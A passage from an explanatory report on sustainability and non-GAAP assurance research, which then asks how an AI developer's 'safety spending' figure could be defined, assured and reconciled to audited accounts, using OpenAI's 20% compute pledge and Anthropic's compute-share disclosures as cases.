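The students noticed the difference between the two levels, but their confidence was only 0.89 points lower for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, compared with 1.72 points for the auditors. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in reasonable assurance, but the students were more confident than the auditors in limited assurance, which is the level most companies buy.

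The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The gap of 0.69 points is about a third of a standard deviation, so many students were less confident than the average auditor. The test of whether the gap was larger for limited assurance gave a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it passed only because the test was one-tailed, meaning it counted only differences in the predicted direction. As Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge, the auditors' ratings are a benchmark rather than the right answer.

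On the other hand, the experiment may understate the problem. Participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue, whereas ordinary readers can skip the assurance report.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether readers distinguish the two levels. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, found that assurance made environmental and social information seem more reliable, but that the level made no overall difference. The level mattered only in combination with the type of provider. Readers had more confidence in reasonable assurance from a top-tier accounting firm than from a specialist consultant, but the provider made no difference for limited assurance.

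Better wording might help readers understand the level of assurance. Low and Boo found in 2012 that less-informed readers could tell the levels apart more easily if each report contrasted its level with the other. Under the US standards, a limited assurance report mentions the higher level, but a reasonable assurance report doesn't mention the lower one. According to AB magazine's *Get ready for ISSA 5000*, practitioners are responsible for being transparent about what assurance means. A sentence explaining that the practitioner has not compared the company's definition with stricter alternatives might also help, but Low and Boo's result concerns only the level.

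### Readers who assume that someone has checked

Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance on the believability*, recruited 153 people online in the United States. All had bought shares in the past year, but none traded for a living. Participants read a fictional drinks company's greenhouse gas figures, which were about 60% better or worse than the industry average. The figures came with limited assurance, reasonable assurance or no assurance report.

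Of the 67 people whose materials never mentioned assurance, 62 thought someone had verified the figures to some extent, and 52 thought the verification was at least moderate. The question may have encouraged this by asking to what extent the figures "were verified". Even so, the result suggests that a company can get some of the credit for assurance without paying for it.

Sheldon and Jenkins also measured how believable people found the company's report, on a scale from −3 to +3. When the company reported good results, the average was 1.44 with no assurance, 2.08 with limited assurance and 1.65 with reasonable assurance. Only limited assurance produced a statistically significant improvement over no assurance. The difference between limited and reasonable assurance could easily be chance, since these groups had only 25 and 18 people. The researchers also excluded 107 of the original 260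 participants, mostly for failing checks of whether they understood the materials.

Assurance made no significant difference to how believable companies' reports of bad results were. Sheldon and Jenkins warn that companies with good news could use limited assurance to manage impressions.

Financial analysts may be suspicious of a low level of assurance that would reassure a casual reader. In a 2018 study by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues, analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a low level of assurance on its environmental disclosures than one with no assurance. They may have wondered why the company had not bought the higher level.

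### What the records of real companies can show

Archival studies use real companies' reports and share prices, so they avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. But researchers usually can't observe the correct figure, which makes it hard to test whether assurance improves accuracy.

Many studies score the assurance statement instead. *USYD-DEAKIN-AUASB Sustainability Assurance Research Workshop* (Zhou, Simnett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes one such study by García-Sánchez and three co-authors, which has not been peer reviewed. The study covers 604 large companies in 50 countries from 2011 to 2017. The statements had a broader scope and described more intensive work after a company changed its assurance provider.

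A new provider may have checked more thoroughly, or may just have used a longer template. The companies also chose when to change provider, and some may have wanted a more favourable statement. None of this shows whether the figures became more accurate.

Talbot and Boiral (2018) examined energy-sector disclosures and found widespread failures to follow the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, even after accountants had audited the disclosures. This shows that assurance does not guarantee compliance, but it does not show whether the disclosures would have been worse without assurance.

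Counting later corrections, or restatements, has a different problem, because assurance can lead to restatements by uncovering errors. Suppose the invented company and a competitor both publish a green share of 75% when the correct figure under their definitions is 70%. The invented company's practitioner finds the error the following year, and the company restates its figure. Nobody checks the competitor's figure, so it stays at 75%. A researcher who treated restatements as a sign of poor quality would rank the competitor higher, although assurance had made the invented company's figure more accurate. If the practitioner had found the error before publication, the company would not have needed to restate the figure.

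Share prices are also hard to interpret. Sheldon and Jenkins cite a 2014 study by Peters and Romi, which found that assurance from accountants had become more relevant to companies' market value. But companies that buy assurance may also have better data, better managers or more demanding investors, any of which could affect their share prices.

In an experiment, researchers decide which companies have assurance, so these differences don't arise. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why investors want to see more CSR reporting from companies*, Hoang and Trotman found that independent assurance on social responsibility information can raise investors' estimates of a company's value, depending on the type of assurance report. A higher estimate shows that the report influenced investors, but they may not have understood what it covered.

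### When expert readers protect everyone else

Most people will never read a basis of preparation, but analysts, regulators and specialist researchers might, and their work can protect others.

According to Texas McCombs' *Adjusted Earnings Don't Fool Investors*, Griffin and McInnis studied more than 70,000 quarterly earnings announcements by US public companies between 2003 and 2021. The announcements involved pay in shares or share options, which accounting rules treat as an expense but many companies leave out of their adjusted earnings. The two researchers found that investors accounted for the missing expense when pricing the shares. An analyst who reads the reconciliation also protects small shareholders who read only the headline, because both pay the same price.

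This protection depends on the company publishing the size of the missing cost and on traders being able to profit from that information. The adjusted earnings were also unaudited. Given what Anderson and colleagues found, it is unclear whether investors would be as sceptical of adjusted earnings that an auditor had checked.

Share prices don't help people who use a figure for purposes other than investing. Suppose a customer chooses the invented company over a competitor because its power is 70% green. An analyst may know that certificates account for 30 of those 70 percentage points, but that doesn't help the customer unless the analyst publishes it or the company changes how it reports the figure.

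A regulator can make a company change its figure or explain it better, but can't examine every figure closely. Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms’ Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, found that the SEC was more likely to send comment letters to companies that had poor results under GAAP and emphasised their own measures. Companies that excluded larger amounts were not more likely to receive them. A successful company may therefore attract less scrutiny than a struggling one, even if it excludes more.

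Campaign groups can also check these metrics, as Global Witness did when it recalculated the renewable share of Shell's capital expenditure. It needed enough detail to separate wind and solar projects from gas, and a public complaint to draw attention to the result. Outsiders could not do the same for Philip Morris International's research share, because some of the criteria were in internal guidelines.

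### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers have tested how readers respond to different levels of assurance, types of provider and report formats. In an experiment with 436 nonprofessional US investors, Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) compared separate sustainability assurance reports with ones combined with assurance on financial information. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether readers react differently to assurance when the company wrote the criteria itself.

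Two studies come fairly close to addressing this question. Bhaskar and colleagues found that confidence in a water disclosure did not depend on whether the reporting standards were designed for investors or for a wider group, but outside bodies, not the reporting companies, wrote both kinds of standard. *To Trust or not to Trust*, Keck's (2024) master's thesis on electric car makers, found that binding guidelines and an audit increased trust in sustainability information. But it compared an older EU law that required neither with a newer one that required both, so it appears unable to separate their effects.

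A better test would show everyone the same figure and definition. For the invented company, all participants could see the headline figure of 70% and a note explaining that 40 GWh came from its panels and the wind farm, 30 GWh from the grid with certificates, and 30 GWh from the grid without certificates. The researchers would tell half the participants that the company wrote the definition and the other half that a recognised standards body did. Half of each group would also receive a clean report giving reasonable assurance.

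Participants would then answer three questions:

- How likely is it that the company calculated the figure correctly?
- How good is the definition as a measure of green power?
- What percentage of the company's power came from its own panels and the wind farm?

Assurance should raise readers' confidence in the calculation. It could also reasonably raise their rating of the definition a little, because the practitioner must have judged it suitable. The researchers could ask practitioners the same questions to see how much of an increase is justified. If assurance raised other readers' ratings of the definition much more than practitioners', that would support the critics' concern that readers mistake assurance for approval.

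The correct answer to the last question is 40%, with or without assurance. Suppose people without an assurance report gave an average answer of 45%, and people with one gave 60%. That would suggest assurance had made them rely more on the headline and less on the note. If the effect appeared only when the company wrote the definition, the case for outside criteria would be stronger. If the effect was the same whoever wrote the definition, outside criteria would not solve the problem, and clearer assurance reports might help more.

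The experiment would need many more participants than most of the earlier ones. Suppose the effect of assurance differed by 0.7 points on an 11-point scale depending on who wrote the definition. If ratings varied as much as those collected by Bhaskar and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 900 people. The researchers could also give some participants only the headline and a link to the note, and record how many opened it. Running the same test with analysts would show whether expert readers avoid the mistake.

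## Would an AI developer's definition of safety spending pass the test?

AI developers' public claims about their safety resources have mostly been about computing power and staff, not money. The best-known claim led to a dispute because the company announced a percentage without a basis of preparation.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this effort. Later in the announcement, OpenAI said the 20% would be used over four years for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and that it expected many teams to contribute.

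Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of these people also told Kahn that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, then most of the compute in the fourth year.

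In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would honour the pledge. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would. Altman then wrote in a social media post, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company". By then, the pledge had appeared in several versions.

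| | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening paragraph | Compute secured by July 2023 | The Superalignment effort | Not stated for the compute |
| Announcement, later paragraph | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | Four years |
| Senators' question | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
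| OpenAI's reply, as reported | OpenAI's computing resources | Safety-related research | Multiple years |
| Altman's post | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

These differences could change the result greatly. If OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold after July 2023, 20% of the original pool would be 2% of the new total. "Safety efforts" could include blocking harmful requests to today's products, which has little to do with controlling a future superintelligence. Since the four years run until July 2027, OpenAI could leave most of the work until the end without breaking the promise as worded.

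Kahn's sources and OpenAI could therefore both be right if the Superalignment team got little compute while other safety work got plenty. The later paragraph of the announcement gives some support to OpenAI's broader reading, but not to counting every kind of safety work toward the pledge. A practitioner could not have settled the dispute, because OpenAI's public wording was too vague for anyone to tell whether a figure was a misstatement.

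### Staff counts, a sample week and a prospectus

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, asks them in a survey how many technical staff work on teams focused primarily on technical safety research. Companies are supposed to count each person once, by their main team. The survey's examples of such research include interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and tests for dangerous capabilities. These instructions are a rough set of criteria written by an organization that uses the figure.

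Few companies have given a headcount. In the 2025 answers published by the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk's xAI reported one team of three people and another of one. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said the information was confidential, and OpenAI mentioned "multiple teams" without giving their sizes. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reported "10+" people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or projects but gave no numbers.

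Even the available numbers measure different things. Z.ai's staff work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The larger of xAI's two teams combined that kind of work with longer-term research.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The paper presents three kinds of measurement, one of them on how the company allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute for research and development driven by AI itself.

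Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic described these figures as conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. Capability here means how much an AI system can do. This rule for mixed work is more specific than anything in OpenAI's pledge.

Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data and have them monitor metrics like these. The evaluators might well catch errors, but their work would be an assurance engagement only if they also gathered evidence against stated criteria and published a conclusion.

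Dollar figures are harder to find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. But the money is the first part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers health, so the share for AI safety is unclear. The $1 billion is also what the foundation plans to invest, rather than what the developer has spent.

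Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft IPO prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. It also reported spending $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025.

In its later public filing, Anthropic described compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a developer runs its chips this way, its accounts can show what the chips cost, but only other records can show what they were used for.

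### Which standard would apply

ISAE 3000 does not cover audits or reviews of historical financial information, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of the standard defines as information about an entity's past, expressed in financial terms and derived primarily from its accounting system.

Suppose a developer reported that it spent $300 million on safety last year. The figure is financial and concerns the past, but whether it comes primarily from the accounting system depends on how the developer defined safety spending. A safety team's salaries would come from payroll records. The cost of safety experiments would come partly from invoices for chips and partly from usage logs and project labels, which are not accounting records.

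If the $300 million counted as historical financial information, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance would use the auditing standards, including ISA 805, which covers audits of a single item from the financial statements. For limited assurance, the company would ask for a review under a separate set of standards. The developer's definition would face scrutiny either way. An auditor also has to decide whether the rules behind a figure are acceptable, and the auditing standards describe acceptable rules using the same five characteristics.

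A share of compute or staff is not expressed in financial terms, so ISAE 3000 would be the natural choice. A share of spending is less clear-cut, but PwC used ISAE 3000 for Philip Morris International's smoke-free research share, so there is at least one precedent.

ISSA 5000 could apply if the developer presented the figure as sustainability information, for example in a report on its effects on society. A practitioner assuring a US developer's figure might instead use the AICPA's attestation standards, as EY did for Meta.

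A promise about future spending is harder to assure under any of these standards. According to ISAE 3000, there may be less objective evidence for information about the future. A practitioner could report on the compute OpenAI had used for safety so far, but would have much less evidence on whether the company would reach 20% by July 2027.

### Who would use the figure, and for what

To judge whether a definition is relevant, the practitioner needs to know who the intended users are. There is good evidence that people want a figure for safety spending. Five US senators asked OpenAI what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research if it did not intend to honour its 20% commitment. The Future of Life Institute collects staff numbers as evidence for its expert graders. Anthropic says its measurements are for the public, third parties and governments. Investors could also use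 a dollar figure to judge a cost that may bring in no revenue.

No single figure would suit all of these people. When readers' interests vary widely, ISAE 3000 allows the intended users to be limited to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. A developer might choose investors as the intended users and report dollars, or choose lawmakers and report a share of compute.

Which figure is useful depends as much on the decision as on the user. Lawmakers checking whether a company kept its promise need a figure that follows the wording of the promise. If they were considering a legal minimum for safety spending, they would need figures comparable across companies, which criteria written by one company can't guarantee. An investor who suspects that a developer is cutting back needs several years of figures calculated on the same basis.

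The figure could help these users make decisions, but none of them could tell from it whether the developer's systems are safe. A company might spend little because it found a cheap method that works, or spend a lot on research that fails.

The practitioner must also find that the engagement has a rational purpose. Starting from the Future of Life Institute's counting rule would help, because a user of the figure wrote it. A request for assurance on only one favourable week of the year would count against the engagement. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner may also consider whether the client wants to associate the practitioner's name with the information in an inappropriate way, for example by advertising a clean report on a developer's spending as proof that its models are safe.

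Practitioners also need to consider that the developer might want to understate the figure as well as overstate it. A company trying to reassure the public has a reason to report high safety spending, but one selling shares may prefer to look like an ordinary business with its costs under control. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's public filing plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

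### Three candidate definitions

A developer could define safety spending loosely as the cost of "work that makes AI safer". It could count the full cost of named teams. Or it could list the activities that count as safety work and set fixed rules for splitting the cost of work that also serves another purpose. The table applies the five characteristics to each definition.

| | "Work that makes AI safer" | Cost of named teams | Listed activities with splitting rules |
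|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Weak, because users can't tell what the figure includes | Depends on how closely the teams match the work users care about | Strong, if the list reflects what users want to know |
| Completeness | Impossible to judge without a boundary | Leaves out safety work in other teams | Good, if the list is broad and the exclusions are clear |
| Reliability | Fails | Strong, once the developer defines "full cost" | Depends on whether different people classify work alike |
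| Neutrality | Fails | At risk from reorganisations | At risk from generous classification |
| Understandability | Familiar words with no agreed meaning | Good, if the label mentions teams | Harder, because readers must follow the rules |

#### "Work that makes AI safer"

This definition is too vague to be suitable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more accurately may make it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it also improves the product. Applying the definition honestly, one practitioner could count the whole project as safety work and another could count none of it.

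The developer could also choose whichever answer suited it each year. Limited assurance would not help. Narrowing the definition to work "primarily" about safety would help only a little unless the developer also explained how to identify the work's primary purpose.

The definition has a further problem if "makes AI safer" means that the work must succeed. The practitioner would then have to establish how each project affected the safety of future systems, which could be as hard as measuring one company's effect on global temperature. A developer can avoid this by counting money spent on a type of work, whether or not the work succeeds.

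#### The cost of named teams

A practitioner could check a figure calculated under this definition against payroll records, organisation charts and each team's compute use. The developer would have to specify whether "full cost" includes share awards, managers and a portion of shared facilities, but different practitioners should then get similar results.

If a company defines safety spending as the spending of its safety teams, it can change the figure by reassigning staff, even if their work stays the same. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, it assigned the remaining staff to other parts of the company. A metric based on that team would have fallen to zero, even if every researcher had continued the same project. A developer could also raise the figure by moving its product reliability engineers into the safety division.

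Criteria can limit this by requiring the developer to disclose every transfer in or out of the named teams and to recalculate the previous year's figure on the new basis. Even then, a practitioner may struggle to tell an ordinary reorganisation from one meant to improve the figure.

Team names are also a poor guide to what people do. In its survey answer to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic counts both alignment science and safeguards as safety research teams, and the safeguards work includes protections for its current products. Some readers might want only one of these counted. A safety team may also do work that mostly benefits the product, while engineers on other teams may spend half their time on security or testing.

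Even so, the definition could probably pass if the developer gave the figure a name that matched it, such as "cost of our alignment and interpretability teams". If the developer called the same amount "total safety spending", readers might think it covered the whole company, and a practitioner could object that the name was misleading.

#### Listed activities with rules for mixed work

A list of activities defines safety spending by the work done rather than by the team that does it, so a reorganisation should not change the figure. The developer could start with the examples in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which include interpretability, dangerous-capability tests, and research on overseeing and controlling advanced systems. It would then need to say which activities do not count.

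Much of the difficulty comes from projects that serve both safety and capability. Under Anthropic's reported rule, a project that serves the two equally adds nothing to the safety share. If the developer instead divided projects in proportion to their purposes, the same project would add half its compute. Either rule could be suitable, but the developer has to choose one, publish it and apply it every time. Anthropic's rule for ties also needs to be accompanied by a rule for projects that lean slightly toward one purpose.

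A rule is not neutral just because it lowers the figure. It would reassure a reader who suspects the developer of exaggerating, but it could mislead one who wants to know the full cost of safety work. The practitioner would have to consider who the intended users are and whether they know that the rule lowers the figure.

People can also read a figure like this in different ways. Soni described Anthropic's 6% as the safety share of compute used for AI research. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and a reader could take "computing resources" to include the compute that serves customers. If research used two-thirds of a developer's compute, 6% of research compute would be 4% of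 the total.

Before accepting the engagement, practitioners could test whether the developer's written rules are reliable by having two qualified people independently use them to classify the same sample of projects. The rules might be reliable enough if the two people got safety shares of 10% and 11%, but if they got 6% and 15%, the developer would have to tighten the rules or drop the figure. It could also limit the metric to projects that are entirely about safety, as long as it made clear that the total excludes mixed work.

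Few accountants could do this classification alone. ISAE 3000 requires the partner in charge to understand the subject well enough to accept responsibility for the conclusion. The partner may use an outside expert, but must ask about interests and relationships that could threaten the expert's objectivity. This could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since AI safety researchers may have worked for the developer, own its shares or depend on it for funding. The practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion even if the expert does most of the classifying.

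The safety share of spending depends largely on how the developer classifies its projects. If the practitioner excluded classification, as EY excluded labelling at Meta, the engagement would lose much of its value. PwC's testing of categories at Philip Morris International is a better model.

The criteria have to separate safety work from capability work clearly enough that people who would have drawn the line elsewhere still classify the same project the same way. Neither the practitioner nor the expert has to decide where the line really belongs, and researchers may never agree on that.

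### Why the three views reach different verdicts

People who think criteria written and published by the company can be enough would reject the loose definition but could accept either of the others. If trial classifications gave consistent results, they would probably prefer the list of activities, because it comes closer to what users want to know. Above all, they would want the developer to publish all the rules, including those for mixed work.

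Those who want a company's measure tied to figures that others define would consider even a careful list incomplete without a reconciliation. They would ask the developer to start from the research and development expense in its audited accounts and show how much of it counted as safety spending. The cost of named teams fits this approach best because much of it is already in the accounts. A share of compute fits worst because no accounting rule defines total compute, although the developer could at least reconcile the cost of that compute to its accounts.

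Critics of company-written criteria would object to all three, because in each case the developer decides what counts. They might be most suspicious of the list of activities, because it leaves hundreds of small decisions to the developer's staff. A practitioner who sees only a sample of those decisions may not notice that most are biased in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's survey is a modest step towards the outside definition that critics want, but companies can decline to answer, and most of those that named their teams gave no numbers.

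The groups disagree because each worries most about a different problem. Supporters of published criteria worry about a figure nobody can interpret, like OpenAI's 20%. Those who want a reconciliation worry about a figure that readers can't trace to audited accounts. Critics worry that the developer will choose a definition that makes it look good, and that a clean assurance report will discourage readers from questioning that choice. A developer could largely address the first two concerns by publishing more, but the third would remain as long as it wrote the definition itself.

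## What a usable basis of preparation for safety spending would disclose

How much a developer would have to publish is easiest to see with an example. An invented AI developer reports $10,000 million of research and development expense in its audited accounts. Three parts of that expense have an obvious claim to count as safety spending:

- Its safety teams, the computing they use and the evaluations they run cost $500 million.
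- Security, such as protecting its models from theft, cost $300 million.
- Mixed post-training cost $1,200 million. Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training in which the developer adjusts how the model behaves. Here the same work taught models to refuse dangerous requests and to be more useful to customers.

The table shows four definitions the developer could choose.

| What the developer counts | Safety spending, $ million | Share of research expense |
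|---|---|---|
| Safety teams, their computing and evaluations | 500 | 5% |
| The same, plus security | 800 | 8% |
| The same, plus security and a quarter of mixed post-training | 1,100 | 11% |
| The same, plus security and all mixed post-training | 2,000 | 20% |

The developer could receive a clean assurance report under any of these definitions if it wrote the definition down precisely and applied it correctly. A practitioner might object to calling the last figure "safety spending" without qualification, but the developer could probably fix that with a more careful name.

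Suppose the practitioner treats an error of 5% of the $500 million figure, or $25 million, as material. The gap between the narrowest and broadest definitions is $1,500 million, or 60 times that threshold. The practitioner would issue a qualified conclusion over an uncorrected $30 million payroll error, but could accept a choice of definition that quadruples the figure.

Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which definition the developer used, either. A quarter of the mixed post-training costs $300 million, the same as security, so a developer that counted that quarter instead of security would also report 8%.

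A company still has to choose how to define safety spending, but a basis of preparation can let readers see that choice and recalculate the figure if they disagree. To do that, it has to cover about a dozen points.

### Purpose, users and activities

The document should first name the intended users and the decision the figure should help them make. Otherwise the developer can choose a definition first and then find an audience to suit it. The invented developer might write for investors and members of the public who want to know whether safety's share of its research budget is growing or shrinking.

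The choice of users can also affect which assurance standard fits. ISSA 5000 was written mainly for information with a general audience, and according to the IAASB's implementation guide, it has no specific requirements for information designed for particular users, such as a report required by a grant contract. A practitioner may still be able to adapt the standard to a figure that a developer prepares only for one regulator.

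Next, the document should list the activities that count and the ones that don't. Without the exclusions, readers may assume that the figure covers everything they think of as safety. Readers would disagree, for example, about whether monitoring AI agents is a central safety cost or an ordinary cost of using them. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that figure to OpenAI. If the invented developer spent $2,000 million running AI agents for its research, and monitoring them cost another 20%, or $400 million, counting the monitoring would raise its narrowest share from 5% to 9%.

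The list also has to work when staff have a reason to stretch it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts should also be able to agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves a model.

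For a safety spending figure, this favours rules based on what happened to a project's results over rules based on why the team did the work. Records can show whether a technique went into a released model, but whether a project's main aim appears to be safety may depend on who wrote its description.

### Entities and period

A developer should say which legal entities the figure covers. Some developers, such as OpenAI, have an affiliated foundation whose grants may not appear in the developer's research expense. If the invented developer also counted $100 million of a foundation's grants as safety spending, the share would rise from 5% to 6% without the developer spending any more.

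The reporting period should match the financial year in the accounts. Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research compute covered one week in July 2026. A week can demonstrate a method, but the share might be quite different in another week because large training runs start and stop.

Shorter reporting periods are useful for other purposes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies slow down by moving compute away from capability research, and that they publish the allocation every two weeks so that outsiders can check it. A developer could do this and still publish an annual total that ties to its accounts.

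### Staff, computing and overhead

The document should break the total into types of cost. The invented developer's $500 million might consist of:

| Cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Salaries | 120 |
| Share awards to staff | 100 |
| Computing | 200 |
| Outside evaluations | 40 |
| Overhead | 40 |
| Total | 500 |

If the developer excluded share awards from safety spending but included them in research expense, safety spending would be 4% of research expense instead of 5%. The developer should also disclose how it divides overhead, such as buildings and recruitment, between teams, for example by headcount. If the basis of preparation doesn't specify a method, the developer could assign more general costs to the safety teams in a year when it wanted a higher figure.

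Listing spending on staff and computing separately helps because different kinds of safety work need them in different proportions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers compute an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a limit on compute. In the invented case, however, that approach could overlook much of the $220 million the developer spent on safety staff.

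### The price of computing

A developer that owns or leases its chips in bulk has to decide what an hour of computing costs. If the invented developer's safety teams used 100 million chip-hours for their experiments, the total would be $200 million, the amount in the table, at the developer's average cost of $2 an hour. At a market rental price of $3, the same experiments would cost $300 million and the safety share would rise to 6%.

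The second calculation is inconsistent because the research expense in the denominator still includes computing at the price the developer paid. The basis of preparation should therefore state which price to use for computing and require the developer to use it in both the numerator and the denominator.

Different chips also do different amounts of work in an hour, so a simple count of chip-hours would overstate safety teams' share of the computing if they mostly received older chips. Dean and Larsen would convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion ratios. Readers could then check whether the ratios had changed from one period to the next.

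### Rules for mixed work

The rule for mixed post-training matters more than any of these details, because $1,200 million depends on it. The developer has several options:

- It could count no project that also makes a model more capable. Dean and Larsen draw the line this way, treating compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute. With security included, the invented developer's safety share would be 8%.
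- It could divide the cost in proportion to some measure. If a quarter of the computing went on training examples written to teach safe behaviour, a quarter of the cost would count and the share would be 11%.
- It could count only the cost it would have avoided by dropping the safety part. If the training would have gone ahead anyway and the safety examples added just $60 million, the share would be 8.6%.
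- It could count every project with a safety purpose, however small, which gives 20%.

The strict first rule suits Dean and Larsen's purpose. If a company has promised to limit capability research, the more serious mistake is to count some of that research as something else. Westover and Sheffield accept the opposite mistake, counting harmless work as capability work, for the same reason. That reason doesn't apply to an investor who wants to know the full cost of safety.

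Whichever rule the developer chooses for counting mixed work, it should publish the full $1,200 million spent on that work beside the headline figure. Readers who think half of it should count can then add $600 million themselves.

The document should also explain who applies the rule. Dean and Larsen suggest a combination of AI and human classification. A developer with thousands of projects or jobs to sort would have good reason to use AI. But Anthropic acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today. A developer that relied on its own model should publish how many of the model's classifications people checked and how often they disagreed with it.

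### The denominator

Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company might divide its compute. Capability research takes 64%, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4%, classifiers that check for misuse take another 4%, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. Research with little effect on capabilities is then almost 6% of research compute. Adding the misuse classifiers and dividing by all compute would give 8%. Neither figure would be a pure safety share, because research that doesn't make models more capable isn't necessarily about safety.

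Press reports differ on what Anthropic's 12% figure measures. Business Today describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would mean it does not measure safety. A developer can prevent this confusion by stating the numerator and denominator next to every percentage.

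A company should also publish the dollar amounts, because safety's share of spending can fall while safety spending rises. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If a company with that growth had doubled its spending on safety computing, safety's share of the expense would still have fallen by almost half.

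If a developer reports the share of its compute that goes to safety, readers may be able to check its total compute against an outside estimate. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the computing power used by five large developers, including capacity rented from other companies. Such estimates are too rough to confirm a 5% share. But if a developer's stated total were half of Epoch AI's estimate, readers would have good reason to ask whether the developer had left out rented chips.

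### Reconciliation to the audited accounts

The hypothetical developer can use one short table to show how its headline figure relates to its research expense, much as companies do for adjusted profit.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Research and development expense in the audited accounts | 10,000 |
| Other research | −7,600 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | −400 |
| Mixed post-training | −1,200 |
| Security | −300 |
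| Safety teams, their computing and evaluations | 500 |

This also gives readers most of what they need to calculate the alternative shares. The auditor has tested the first line as part of the accounts, but not how the developer divides it. A practitioner would have to test that division separately, using time records, compute logs and project descriptions.

Even so, the table would prevent some errors. Its lines have to add up to $10,000 million, so the developer could not count a security engineer under both security and the safety teams. It would also expose costs that belong elsewhere in the accounts. Suppose $100 million of the security cost was an administrative expense, outside the $10,000 million. Under the definition that includes security, the developer would then have to leave that amount out and report 7%, or add it to both the numerator and the denominator and report 7.9%.

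### Uncertainty

Some of these amounts are estimates, and the developer should publish a range for any that could change the result. Suppose two people independently apply the rule for mixed post-training, and one attributes 20% of the cost to safety and the other 30%. The 11% share could then be anywhere from 10.4% to 11.6%. The dollar estimate could be off by $60 million in either direction, slightly more than 5% of the $1,100 million total.

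Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure include an estimated error rate, an analysis of possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the disclosures may be accurate enough to show whether capability research has fallen from two-thirds of the total to a fifth. They would be of little use for measuring a safety share of 5%, because the possible error would be larger than the share itself.

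A developer would therefore need to measure the error in the safety category itself, because records designed to show a slowdown may not be precise enough for a safety figure.

### Changes and restated comparatives

In its second year, the invented developer's research expense rises to $13 billion. Its safety teams, their computing and evaluations together cost $520 million, and security costs $400 million. The developer used the narrowest definition of safety spending in the first year, but now decides to include security.

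| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Research expense, $ million | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Share without security | 5% | 4% |
| Share with security | 8% | 7.1% |
| Share in the headline | 5% | 7.1% |

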